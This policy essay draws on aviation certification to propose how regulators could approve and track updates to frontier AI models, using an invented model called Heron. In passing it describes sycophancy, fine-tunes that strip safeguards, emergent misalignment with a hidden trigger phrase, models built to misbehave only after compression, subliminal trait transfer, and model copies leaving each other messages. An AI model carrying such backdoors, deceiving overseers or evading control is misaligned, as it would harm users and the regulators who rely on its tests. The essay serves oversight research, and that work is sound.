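| Part of the plan | Eye-disease software | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications: the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Accept photographs from a second type of camera | Retrain every ten weeks on newer text |
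| Modification protocol: how it will develop, test and release them, with pass marks set in advance | Test on 900 patients from clinics that supplied no training data; detect at least 87% of cases | Repeat every automated test; ten experienced testers must still fail to get an attack out of the model |
| Impact assessment: the benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | The new camera may blur some images, so the software will reject blurred ones | Newer text may describe new attack methods, so Northfield will remove them |

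The plan for the eye software is convincing because the product does one task and the change can affect it in only a few ways. Retraining Heron could affect anything it does, so its protocol would have to repeat most of the tests behind the original approval. Salvador points out that many tests, particularly automated ones, cost a lot to set up but little to run again. Human testers would be the main expense in repeating the tests, and a plan could reserve them for larger updates.

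Plans would work best for narrow changes, such as a new language for the website or a stricter filter. A plan that let Northfield "improve the model" would give the regulator nothing to check.

The law behind these plans also guards against gradual decline. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version the FDA originally authorised.

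An AI regulator should likewise require developers to compare every update with the approved version. Suppose that Heron's filter misses 1% of harmful requests when the regulator approves it, and the plan lets each update miss up to a tenth more than the version before it. The filter could miss 1.6% after five updates and almost 7% after 20, without any update breaking the rule. If Northfield had to measure the same limit against the approved version, the filter could never miss more than 1.1%.

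However, a plan would not have prevented the GPT-4o failure. The list of permitted changes could easily have included "Make better use of user feedback", and the model would have passed a protocol made up of the tests OpenAI used at the time.

### Approving the update process

A regulator could instead approve a developer's process for making updates, much as the FAA can agree on a method for minor changes. It might require Northfield to test every update, release it to a small share of users first, and keep the previous version ready in case it has to be restored. This would cover changes that nobody predicted when Heron was approved.

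Salvador's periodic retests of a released model would do part of this job. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) would add oversight of retraining and continuous monitoring for drift. Drift here means that the inputs or outputs no longer resemble those the engineers saw in training, which can happen even if the model hasn't changed. If Heron's customers began using it mainly to run company networks, the original tests would be a weaker guide to its risks. But the study found that guidance for systems already in service is still vague or relies on whatever developers and operators do themselves.

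OpenAI already had an update process in April 2025 and followed it. The weakness was that OpenAI gave less weight to the experts' doubts than to the favourable numbers. A regulator could require a developer to investigate such doubts before release and to write down why it went ahead. This modest rule might have made a difference to GPT-4o.

### Knowing which version is running

Approval works only if people can tell which version the regulator approved. The weights are easy to identify with a hash, a short code that a program can compute from a file of any size. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and constructing a different file with the same hash is impractical.

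Northfield would need to record a hash for Heron's weights, system prompt, filters and surrounding software, and list its tools and settings. Changing any of these would create a new version with its own identifier. Developers often test two versions on different users at the same time, so each conversation should be labelled with the identifier of the version that produced it.

An incident report could then name the exact version involved, and a hospital could keep using the version it had tested. The A320 directive depended on records like these. It listed the affected models by designation and separated aircraft with the suspect computer from the rest, so only about 550 of 2,007 American aircraft might have needed work.

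A hash shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. It also can't cover things outside Northfield's control, such as the websites Heron reads or the databases customers connect to Heron.

### Fixes that cannot wait

Delay is most dangerous when the new version repairs a fault. If OpenAI had needed a 30-day review to restore the old GPT-4o, and had applied on April 28, users would have had the sycophantic version until May 28, or no GPT-4o at all.

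Returning to an approved version should require only a notice to the regulator, because the regulator has already examined the evidence for it. The exception is when criminals have learned how to get past the old version's safeguards. Going back would let them bypass those safeguards again, so the regulator has to be able to remove versions from the approved list.

Switching off a tool is also usually safe to do at once. A new system prompt is riskier because it creates a combination of model and prompt that nobody has tested for long. But OpenAI was probably right to change the prompt on Sunday night, since the alternative was to leave a known problem in place until the older version was back.

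Changes to a model's weights are the hardest case. Developers routinely fine-tune a released model when someone finds a way round its safeguards. Salvador would have them notify the regulator and generally keep the model available. If the change is significant, the regulator would rerun a sample of the tests. Salvador warns that such a change could cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it.

Developers would also be tempted to describe ordinary updates as safety fixes to avoid the queue. A temporary approval would discourage this. Aviation already has one, the provisional amendment to a type certificate, which lapses after six months unless the FAA approves the full amendment first. Many models don't stay current for six months, so an AI regulator might allow 30 days. Northfield could release an urgent repair immediately, but it would have to go back to an approved version if it didn't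 produce the evidence for full approval within that time.

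## When a fine-tuned or derived model would need a new approval

A temporary approval would let Northfield release an urgent repair to Heron, but the regulator would still have to decide how much of the changed model to examine and which requirements to apply. Aviation regulators use the changed-product rule to decide both. Boeing and the FAA followed that rule for the 737 MAX, and investigators found weaknesses in it after the plane's two crashes.

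### How the FAA sorts changes

The FAA adopted the modern version of the rule in 2000. Manufacturers were bringing it fewer completely new designs and more old ones with repeated changes, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). A proposed change goes through up to four steps:

1. The manufacturer classifies the change as minor or major.
2. The FAA decides whether a major change is so extensive that it needs a new type certificate. Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, it considers changes in design, power, thrust and weight.
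3. If the old certificate can stay, the FAA decides whether the change is significant. A significant change must normally meet the requirements in force on the day of the application. Other changes can meet older ones, though not older than those in the original certificate.
4. The manufacturer can ask for exceptions, which let old requirements stand even when the change is significant.

Under the eCFR, a change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification are no longer valid. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), written by a group that advises the FAA, gives examples. Converting a passenger aircraft to carry cargo changes its configuration, and making the whole wing from composite instead of metal changes its construction.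 Pressurising an unpressurised cabin invalidates the assumptions. Going from four engines to two is a larger change and would need a new certificate.

Even when a change is significant, parts of the aircraft that it does not affect can stay under their old requirements. Affected parts can too, if the FAA finds that the newer requirement would add little safety or would be impractical to meet.

These exceptions are sensible because having to bring the whole design up to date with every change would discourage manufacturers from improving old aircraft. The risk is that a design can keep some of its original requirements for decades.

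Other companies can also change a manufacturer's design. A firm that converts old passenger aircraft into freighters, for instance, needs a supplemental type certificate. Under the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, this consists of the FAA's approval of the change and the type certificate already issued for the aircraft. The firm has to satisfy the changed-product rule, as the manufacturer would, but it doesn't have to prove the rest of the aircraft safe again. It can then give others written permission to make the same change.

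### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 in December 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth aircraft derived from it. According to the House Transportation Committee, which investigated the programme after the MAX crashes, Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous generation when it applied to certify the MAX in June 2012, including 94 in the aircraft's systems. The FAA agreed that the MAX as a whole was a significant change, but its staff had no doubt that the aircraft could stay on the 737's existing certificate.

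Some of the requirements for the MAX therefore dated from 1967, some from Boeing's application, and others from the years between. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) noted exceptions to about 40 regulations. The FAA had set up the review panel after the crashes, with experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

One exception was for cockpit warnings. Newer airliners have a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing knew in 2012 that the MAX's alerts would not meet the latest rule. In an internal presentation, Boeing planned to argue that compliance was impractical because the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and warned that complying could mean a lot of extra training for pilots who already flew 737s. The FAA accepted the argument. According to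 the House Transportation Committee, some experts told reporters that a modern alerting system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents.

The accidents began with a different part of the design. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the aircraft more likely to pitch up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds, but did not redo its analysis of what would happen if something failed.

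A Lion Air MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total. In both cases, faulty readings from the sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the changed-product process had worked well enough for separate changes but had not adequately addressed their combined effects, how systems worked together, or how pilots would react. Reviewers had to examine each change and the areas it affected. The clearest example of what this missed is the sensor, which fell outside the review because Boeing had not changed it and MCAS did not affect it. But MCAS could move the tail in response to the sensor's readings, so a wrong reading mattered much more than before.

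The panel recommended that reviewers also look at areas that affect a change, and assume a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. It criticised the FAA's guidance on when a design needs a new certificate, because the guidance focused on large structural changes and under it no software change was big enough to require one.

People disagree about whether a new certificate would have prevented the crashes. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary asked a range of experts, and each said that it would not have made the aircraft safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told senators that this was "utterly incorrect". The House Transportation Committee thought a new certificate might have helped, because engineers would have had to consider all the aircraft's functions together. But the 787 was an entirely new design, and its reviewers still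 missed the battery flaw. The kind of certificate probably matters less than what the reviewers examine.

The FAA is still deciding how to revise the rule. The *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) asked for objective criteria for deciding when a change needs a new certificate. One idea is a "reference type design", a fixed version of the aircraft against which the FAA would measure all later changes together. The committee does not generally favour the idea, but in July 2026 it offered a compromise on how it might work.

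### How much a little fine-tuning can change

An AI regulator would find it harder to say which areas a change affects. A firm that converts an airliner into a freighter knows it has not changed the engines. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that a model uses for almost everything, so a change meant for one task can alter how the model behaves in others.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues published the first widely known evidence of this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They spent less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The share of 330 other harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

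Harmless training data can weaken safeguards too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A customer trying only to improve an assistant could cause this without noticing, because their own work wouldn't involve harmful requests.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were what the researchers called misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

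The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. The effect disappeared when the person in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The researchers could also hide the problem by training the model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. That model seemed normal without the phrase, so a regulator who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

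*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. The effect appeared in models with only half a billion weights, and in a larger model when the researchers trained only a very small add-on to its weights.

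The experiments don't show that most fine-tuning is dangerous. The researchers chose questions likely to reveal the problem, so misaligned answers would probably be less common in ordinary conversations. The damage can also be easy to repair. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a model that had become misaligned in this way. But the repair is also a small change with a wide effect, which supports the view that the size of a change is a poor guide to its consequences.

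### Measuring the change by compute

The two best-known legal tests nevertheless depend on the size of the modification. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the AI Act's duties for developers if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much compute that was, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 operations for the most capable models. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to be that large. When the original developer continues to train its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model.

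Under California's vetoed S.B. 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Smaller modifications would have produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care that it didn't cause a disaster.

Heron took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so the European threshold for modifying it would be 10^26 and the Californian one 3 × 10^25. A common rule of thumb gives the compute for a fine-tuning run:

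operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose Heron has 500 billion weights, and someone trains it on ten harmful examples of 200 tokens (pieces of words) each, going through them five times. The training processes 10,000 tokens and takes about 3 × 10^16 operations. The European threshold is more than three billion times that.

Compute is a better guide to how much ability someone has added to a model. Teaching advanced biology to a model that knows almost none is likely to take a lot of training, while removing a model's reluctance to answer questions about pathogens may take very little. A threshold of one third would therefore be a reasonable way to decide who has built something close to a new model, but a bad way to decide whether an approved model is still safe.

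### Looking at the result

Anthropic's framework avoids this problem by basing the requirement on what the new version can do. A large developer would have to publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities, tests and limitations, if the model is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than anything the developer has released before. It would also have to publish one if it releases the model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability.

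Unlike either compute test, the second condition would catch a ten-example fine-tune that removed Heron's refusals. But the developer has to test the model to find out whether anything material has changed, and it judges that itself. The only consequence is a published document. A regulator could use the same two conditions to decide when a model needs a new approval.

Under *Certified Safe*, a safety fix to an approved model requires only notice to the regulator, plus a sample of retests if the change is significant. Qi and colleagues' results suggest retesting after every safety fix, even a tiny one.

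### Six changes to Heron

The table below applies each rule to six changes. Where a rule doesn't mention the change directly, the entry gives the most likely reading. A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them.

| Change | EU guidelines | S.B. 1047 | Anthropic's framework | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield patches a safety flaw | Same model | Northfield stays responsible | No new system card | Notice to the regulator, then a sample of retests |
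| A customer fine-tunes Heron for its call centre | No developer's duties for the customer | Northfield stays responsible | No new system card | Legal only if the approval allows it |
| Northfield sells a compressed version | Same model | Northfield stays responsible | New system card if the safeguards are materially weaker | Probably a sample of retests |
| An outsider merges Heron with another model | No developer's duties, because merging uses little compute | Northfield probably stays responsible | Nothing, unless the outsider is a very large developer | Legal only if the approval allows it |
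| A rival trains its own model on Heron's answers | A separate model, judged by its own compute | Covered only above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Covered only if the rival is a very large developer | Needs approval above 10^26 operations |
| Northfield lets Heron run programs | Same model | Northfield stays responsible | New system card if Heron becomes materially more capable | Needs permission, because the approval lists permitted uses |

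In Europe, Northfield would still have to assess and reduce the risks of the changed version, even though the Commission would treat it as the same model.

The safety patch should be the easiest case. Northfield needs to release it quickly, and the regulator can compare the old and new versions on the same tests. All four rules allow this. The main danger is that the patch fixes one problem and causes another, so the routine should include a few unrelated tests.

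Customers' fine-tunes are harder to handle because there could be thousands of them. Separate approvals would be unworkable for a call centre that retrains its assistant every week. If the fine-tuning happens on Northfield's own computers, Northfield can screen the training data, run automated tests on each new version, and refuse to switch on a version that fails. The regulator could then approve the service as a whole, including its tests. The tests wouldn't catch every hidden trigger, but they would catch a customer who had trained away Heron's refusals.

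Compression reduces the memory a model needs, often by storing each weight less precisely. It usually changes behaviour only slightly, so repeating the automated tests would often be enough. But testing only the full version would be a mistake. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues made models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved after a standard form of compression. Someone could put such a model through every test at full precision, then publish it for other people to compress.

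Merging shows the weakness of compute tests most clearly, because it requires little or no training. Someone could combine Heron with a version that had lost its safeguards, and the result might keep Heron's abilities but lose its refusals. A regulator could infer little about the merged model from the approval of one or even both of the originals, so it would have to test the merged model as a new version.

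The rival's model is the hardest to classify. Training a model on another model's answers, called distillation, can transfer a lot of ability at a much lower cost. The rival's model contains none of Heron's weights, so it isn't a modified Heron in the way a freighter is a modified airliner, but it may still inherit some of Heron's faults. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained another copy of the original model on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment could spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with obvious bad associations.

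The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, so a rival with its own base model would be less exposed. A regulator would worry more that the distilled model might have Heron's dangerous abilities without having used enough compute to need approval. Anthropic proposes that large developers watch for unauthorised distillation, and that channels be created for reporting it to the government. That might help identify a rival, but if the rival was a small company, its model would still fall outside the framework. A threshold based on a model's abilities would deal with this case better than any rule based on its origin.

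Giving a model new tools is the closest parallel to the 737 MAX. Suppose Heron has a filter to remove hidden instructions from web pages, and it misses 1% of the instructions. While Heron can only write answers, a miss usually results in a strange reply. Once Northfield lets Heron run programs, a missed instruction might make it delete a customer's files. Northfield hasn't changed the filter, and the new tool doesn't affect how it works. A reviewer who looked only at the change and the areas it affected could therefore overlook the filter, just as the reviewers of the MAX overlooked the sensor.

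### A trigger based on assumptions

The most useful part of the aviation rule for AI is probably the one about assumptions. A regulator could list the assumptions behind an approval and require a new review whenever one of them stopped being true. "General configuration" and "principles of construction" don't apply well to models, since a model can keep the same design and training method and still behave very differently.

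Heron's list might include the following:

- Heron cannot run programs on outside computers.
- Customers cannot fine-tune it.
- Ten experienced testers with 100 hours each cannot get it to carry out an attack.
- It scores no higher than the approved version on tests of dangerous biology.

A safety patch would normally leave all four in place, so Northfield would only have to notify the regulator and show it the automated test results. Letting Heron run programs would break the first. The regulator would then review the tool and everything it relied on, including the filter. Northfield could skip repeating tests that the tool could not plausibly affect, but it would have to explain why. For fine-tuning, it would be safer to assume the change affects everything until tests show otherwise, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended for aircraft.

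The list could include only assumptions somebody had thought of, so the regulator would also need the power to call for a review when something unexpected happened. It would also have to consider changes together. Regulations in the eCFR already require the FAA to judge each change in the context of earlier ones, but the MAX shows that this is easy to do badly. The regulator could compare every version of Heron with the one it originally tested, as with gradual changes to a filter, so that the original served as something like a reference type design.

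An AI regulator would also have to decide which requirements a changed model should meet. Its requirements would probably change every few months at first. Making every safety patch meet the newest ones would discourage patches, so small changes should be able to meet the old requirements. Significant changes should meet the current ones, with few exceptions. Boeing could argue for keeping old requirements for the 737 because thousands of pilots already knew its cockpit. That argument is weaker for AI models, because most users can switch to a new version with much less retraining.

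### Who would hold the approval of an open-weight model

So far, Northfield has mostly controlled the changes. Suppose instead the regulator lets it publish Heron's weights. Larkspur, a small company that is also invented, downloads them, fine-tunes Heron to find flaws in software, and offers its version for others to download.

Under aviation's rules, Larkspur would get a supplemental approval for its change and Northfield would keep the original one. This is fair in principle, because Larkspur knows what it changed and Northfield may never have heard of the company. But a supplemental certificate is affordable partly because most of the aircraft stays the same. Larkspur can't easily show that any of Heron's behaviour has stayed the same, so it might have to repeat nearly all of Northfield's tests. A small company could run the automated tests but might not be able to pay for 1,000 hours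 of expert attacks.

S.B. 1047 would have left Northfield responsible for Larkspur's version if the fine-tuning stayed below the threshold. That would have given the company with the most money and knowledge a strong reason to think about misuse before publishing the weights. Supporters of open-weight models objected that developers would stop publishing weights if they had to answer for what strangers did with them. The weakness of the European rule is that nobody may have to examine Larkspur's version as a model. Northfield's duties cover Heron as released, and Larkspur takes on none unless it uses a third of Heron's training compute.

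China's lighter registration for services built on a filed model doesn't solve this either, because it covers only services that connect to the model through the original provider's interface.

A regulator could divide responsibility between Northfield and Larkspur according to the amount of fine-tuning. Before publishing Heron's weights, Northfield would have to show that the model stayed acceptably safe after a stated amount of hostile fine-tuning. Its approval would then apply to any modification within that limit. Larkspur would need its own supplemental approval only if it exceeded the limit or added something the original tests did not cover, such as a tool for attacking networks.

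Research suggests that such a requirement may be possible for some dangers. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject. They could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a request, so the method would not protect against a model that could search for it. The method may also be harder to apply to hacking, because a model that is good at programming already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

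If Northfield could not meet the requirement, the regulator could allow it to offer Heron on a website but not as a download. A company the regulator could identify would then remain responsible for later changes. If Northfield did publish the weights, supplemental approvals would work best for businesses that sell or host modified versions. An altered airliner has an owner, a registration number and maintenance records, but anyone can modify a downloaded model in private and share it under a new name.

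## Aviation's record with delegated findings and what AI could take from it

Every approval, original or supplemental, requires somebody to decide that the evidence is good enough. In American aviation, that person usually works for the manufacturer, since the FAA lets authorised people outside the agency make most of the findings behind a type certificate.

### Why the FAA delegates

An airliner has to meet thousands of detailed requirements, and the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to judge the evidence for all of them. The people who know a new design best also tend to work for the company that produced it. Congress first let aviation regulators delegate this work in the 1920s, and authorities in other countries also delegate it.

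For decades the FAA relied heavily on individual designees. One engineer might have authority to approve stress calculations but not wiring. Some designees were consultants and others worked for manufacturers, but the FAA appointed each of them. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a whole company. The company selects and manages the employees, called unit members, who make findings.

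Boeing received its ODA in 2009. By 2024 its unit had more than 1,000 members, who approved designs, witnessed tests and inspected aircraft, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. A unit member who makes a finding is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it, even though Boeing pays the member's salary.

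The FAA decides which parts of a project to keep for itself, and it can delegate more as the work goes on. It is supposed to delegate designs that are well understood, non-critical or low-risk, and to stay directly involved in anything safety-critical or new. In practice, it delegates more than 90% of certification activities in many cases, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). For the 737 MAX, the share had reached 87% by 2016, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

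A high share isn't alarming in itself, because most findings are routine. It matters much more which findings the FAA keeps.

### What the 737 MAX reviews found

On the MAX, the FAA delegated work that included the plans for the flight controls and the stabiliser. Those plans covered MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both fatal crashes. By its own principle, the FAA should not have delegated them.

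The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in February 2021 that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, until after the first crash. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that nobody could have fully understood the system from the documents Boeing supplied. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had already found that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, across separate documents. The panel thought even extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed engaged, but on MCAS the agency knew too little to make an independent judgement.

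In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of Boeing's authorised employees knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. The House committee found multiple cases in which such employees kept important safety information from the agency because no rule required them to pass it on. Some of them did raise their concerns inside Boeing.

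In a survey Boeing carried out in November 2016, 39% of its authorised representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA had known about the problem for some time. Its investigators had found that employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed that the two people in charge of its unit would not advocate for the company.

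Taking the work back from Boeing would not have solved everything, because FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. One dispute was about the MAX's rudder cables, which fragments from a broken engine might cut. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% thought outsiders influenced the agency enough to affect safety. The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff, is harsher than some other reviews. But Senator Cantwell's office (2020) pointed out that the Joint Authorities Technical Review and a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary both recommended closer contact between the FAA and unit members.

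The FAA was also badly outnumbered. Gates gave the staff of its Boeing office as 47, while Boeing's unit had about 1,400 members in 2021. An agency in that position can check only a sample of the findings, and a random sample is a poor way to catch a rare mistake. Suppose unit members make 400 findings, two of them are wrong, and the FAA redoes 40 chosen at random. Even if its engineers never miss an error, the chance that the sample includes either of the wrong findings is

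1 − (360/400 × 359/399) ≈ 19%

Random checks may still deter carelessness. But the FAA could find the two mistakes reliably only if it knew where mistakes were likely, and on the MAX it lacked the information to judge that.

### The 2020 reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions deal directly with what had gone wrong:

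- The FAA must approve the individual engineers whom a manufacturer chooses for its unit, which partly restores the older system of designees.
- Supervisors who interfere with a unit member's work can face fines.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- Except for routine tasks, the FAA can't delegate a finding until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.

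The evidence on whether this worked is mixed. In 2021 the FAA surveyed 32 of Boeing's unit members, and 35% described an environment that did not support independence (American Machinist, *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight*). That is only about 11 people, and the law was new. Whistleblowers also told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA certification offices were understaffed and that the risk of undue pressure continued.

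Boeing then moved management of its unit away from the design engineers and business divisions, and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members. The expert panel that the act created interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. It concluded in 2024 that the new structure reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish unit members through their pay or by ranking them higher for furloughs. Experienced engineers had also retired during the pandemic, which left less time to train their successors.

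Unit members still come under pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the unit member thought the plane did not comply.

The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the FAA's processes ineffective, but that audit covered factories rather than design approval. The inspector general's website still lists two of the 2021 audit's 14 recommendations as open, including one on the changed-product rule. None of these reviews measured whether delegated findings about designs have become more accurate, which is what an AI regulator would most want to know.

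### When delegation works, and whether AI qualifies

Delegation is safest when the standard leaves little room for judgement. If the rule is that everyone must get out of an aircraft within 90 seconds, two competent engineers watching the same test will nearly always agree, whoever employs them. AI has few requirements like this. A unit member at Northfield could count refusals objectively, but deciding whether Heron's safeguards are "adequate" takes judgement, and an employee who wants to please a manager could easily lean towards yes without being dishonest.

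The regulator also has to be able to redo the work. The FAA had legal access to Boeing's work on MCAS but still didn't understand it. Redoing the work is easier for AI than for aircraft because a model can be copied exactly, but the regulator would need the computing power to run the tests and staff who could tell a good test from a bad one.

Authorised testers would need particular protection at an AI company, because employees often own shares whose value depends partly on successful launches. A tester might lose money by finding a problem, even if no manager applied any pressure. Northfield could pay its testers without shares, keep product managers out of decisions about their pay and promotion, and give them a direct line to the regulator. The regulator should also have to approve any decision to remove a tester. These measures would reduce the pressure on testers, but some would remain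 because Northfield would still employ them.

Novel features are the biggest difficulty. The FAA is meant to make findings about these itself instead of delegating them, and most safety-relevant features of a frontier model are novel. An AI regulator that followed the same principle would therefore begin by making nearly all the important findings itself. This would be more practical than in aviation because there are so few frontier developers.

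It also has to know what is novel. Suppose Northfield's testers notice during training that copies of Heron are leaving messages for one another in shared files. If no requirement covers this, the testers could complete every delegated finding correctly and never report it, much as Boeing's staff failed to report the simulator test. The most useful lesson for AI from the MAX is probably a duty to report surprises, whether or not a requirement covers them.

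The table sorts four sample findings about Heron by how far a regulator could safely delegate them.

| Finding | Delegate it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield protects the weights adequately against theft | Mostly | Assessors can check access controls and encryption against written standards, and the regulator can send its own team to try to break in. It should keep the judgement about foreign intelligence services, which may depend on classified information. |
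| Heron refuses at least 99% of a set of harmful requests | Yes | The result is a count. The regulator can repeat it on an identical copy, with questions Northfield has never seen. |
| Heron does not give significant help with biological weapons | Only the routine tests | Written tests can be a poor guide to what people achieve in a laboratory, so someone has to interpret them. Some of the evidence may be too dangerous to share widely. |
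| Heron will not escape human control | No | There is no agreed test, and Northfield's staff would be judging whether their own employer should stop. |

A finding about refusal rates is easy to delegate partly because it is so narrow. Northfield's staff would only establish that Heron had met the 99% threshold. The regulator would still have to decide whether that threshold was high enough and whether the test used the right questions.

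Keeping the finding on loss of control wouldn't give the regulator the skill to make it well, and for now the regulator might have to rely on much the same evidence as Northfield. But when the evidence is this uncertain, the decision is largely about how much risk to accept, and a company that profits from the release shouldn't make that decision for the public.

The division of work between regulator and company could change with experience, as it did when the FAA withdrew and later restored Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates. An AI regulator could delegate one kind of finding at a time and take it back if it found problems in the spot checks.

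### Private regulators under licence

Delegates who work for the company they assess have a conflict of interest, which a regulator could avoid by delegating to outsiders. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed one way to do this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and could withdraw a licence.

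The government might require that criminals be unable to use Heron for serious attacks on company networks. One private regulator might rely on expert attackers and another on continuous monitoring of Northfield's systems. Both could pay higher salaries than a government agency could and change their methods without waiting for new legislation.

This approach would suit harms that are frequent enough to count. If a private regulator's clients suffered twice as many successful misuse attempts as everyone else's, the government would soon notice. But it couldn't tell from outcomes whether a private regulator was being careless about a catastrophe that hadn't happened yet, so it would have to examine the regulator's methods, and would need much of the expertise it had hoped to buy from outside.

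Competition might also lower standards, as Bullock expects among Illinois's auditors. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that gave top ratings to mortgage securities, many of which then failed. The pressure could be worse in frontier AI because private regulators would have so few customers. If six developers were split evenly among three regulators, a regulator would lose half its clients if one developer left. The government could reduce the danger by assigning regulators to developers, though this would give up some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted.

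### The standards body that Google and Hassabis want

A single industry-funded body would leave developers no other body to choose. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization". In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, set out his own version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Both proposals use the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers, as a model. Brokerage firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

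The two proposals differ in what the body would do before a release. Hassabis wants it to work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test models for dangers such as hacking, biological threats and deception. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own and keep them secret from developers. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

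Google would start by having an outside auditor check once a year whether a company had followed its own published safety framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest to the body that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. In aviation's terms, the developer would show compliance, but nobody would make a finding. Auditors would examine the models themselves later, once the body had adopted technical standards.

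Hassabis's plan would therefore become a fairly demanding approval system, but he doesn't specify who would decide whether the tests were good enough to make compulsory. If the developers had a say, they could put off the decision indefinitely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this gradual start with Amodei's call for a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release.

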